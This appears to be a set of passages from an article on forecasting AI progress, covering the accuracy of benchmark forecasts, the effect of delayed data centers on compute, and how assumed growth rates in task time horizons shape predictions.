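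Forecasts made a year ahead were more accurate. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40% on FrontierMath, against an actual 40.7%, and 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, against an actual 72.6%. The larger errors were in longer-range forecasts, because the effect of a wrong growth rate increases over time. Todd says he was unsure in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one.

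This record doesn't show that late data centers are harmless, because AI companies as a group faced no large shortfall up to June 2026. Unlisted sites made up for late ones, so total American capacity opened close to the planned amount. Nobody knows how much faster progress would have been if every site had opened on time. Compute also takes months to affect capabilities, since a company has to run experiments and train a model on the new chips before releasing anything, so some 2026 delays will affect only 2027 models.

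The assumed growth rate can matter far more than the discount for delay. In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour. A forecaster who expected it to double every seven months would have predicted about 7 hours for November 2026, and one who also subtracted three months for late data centers would have predicted 5.4. The actual figure was up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks. Leaving out the discount would have made the forecast slightly better, but only because that error partly offset the error of assuming too slow a growth rate. With the right growth rate, an unnecessary three-month discount would have made the forecast 44% too low.
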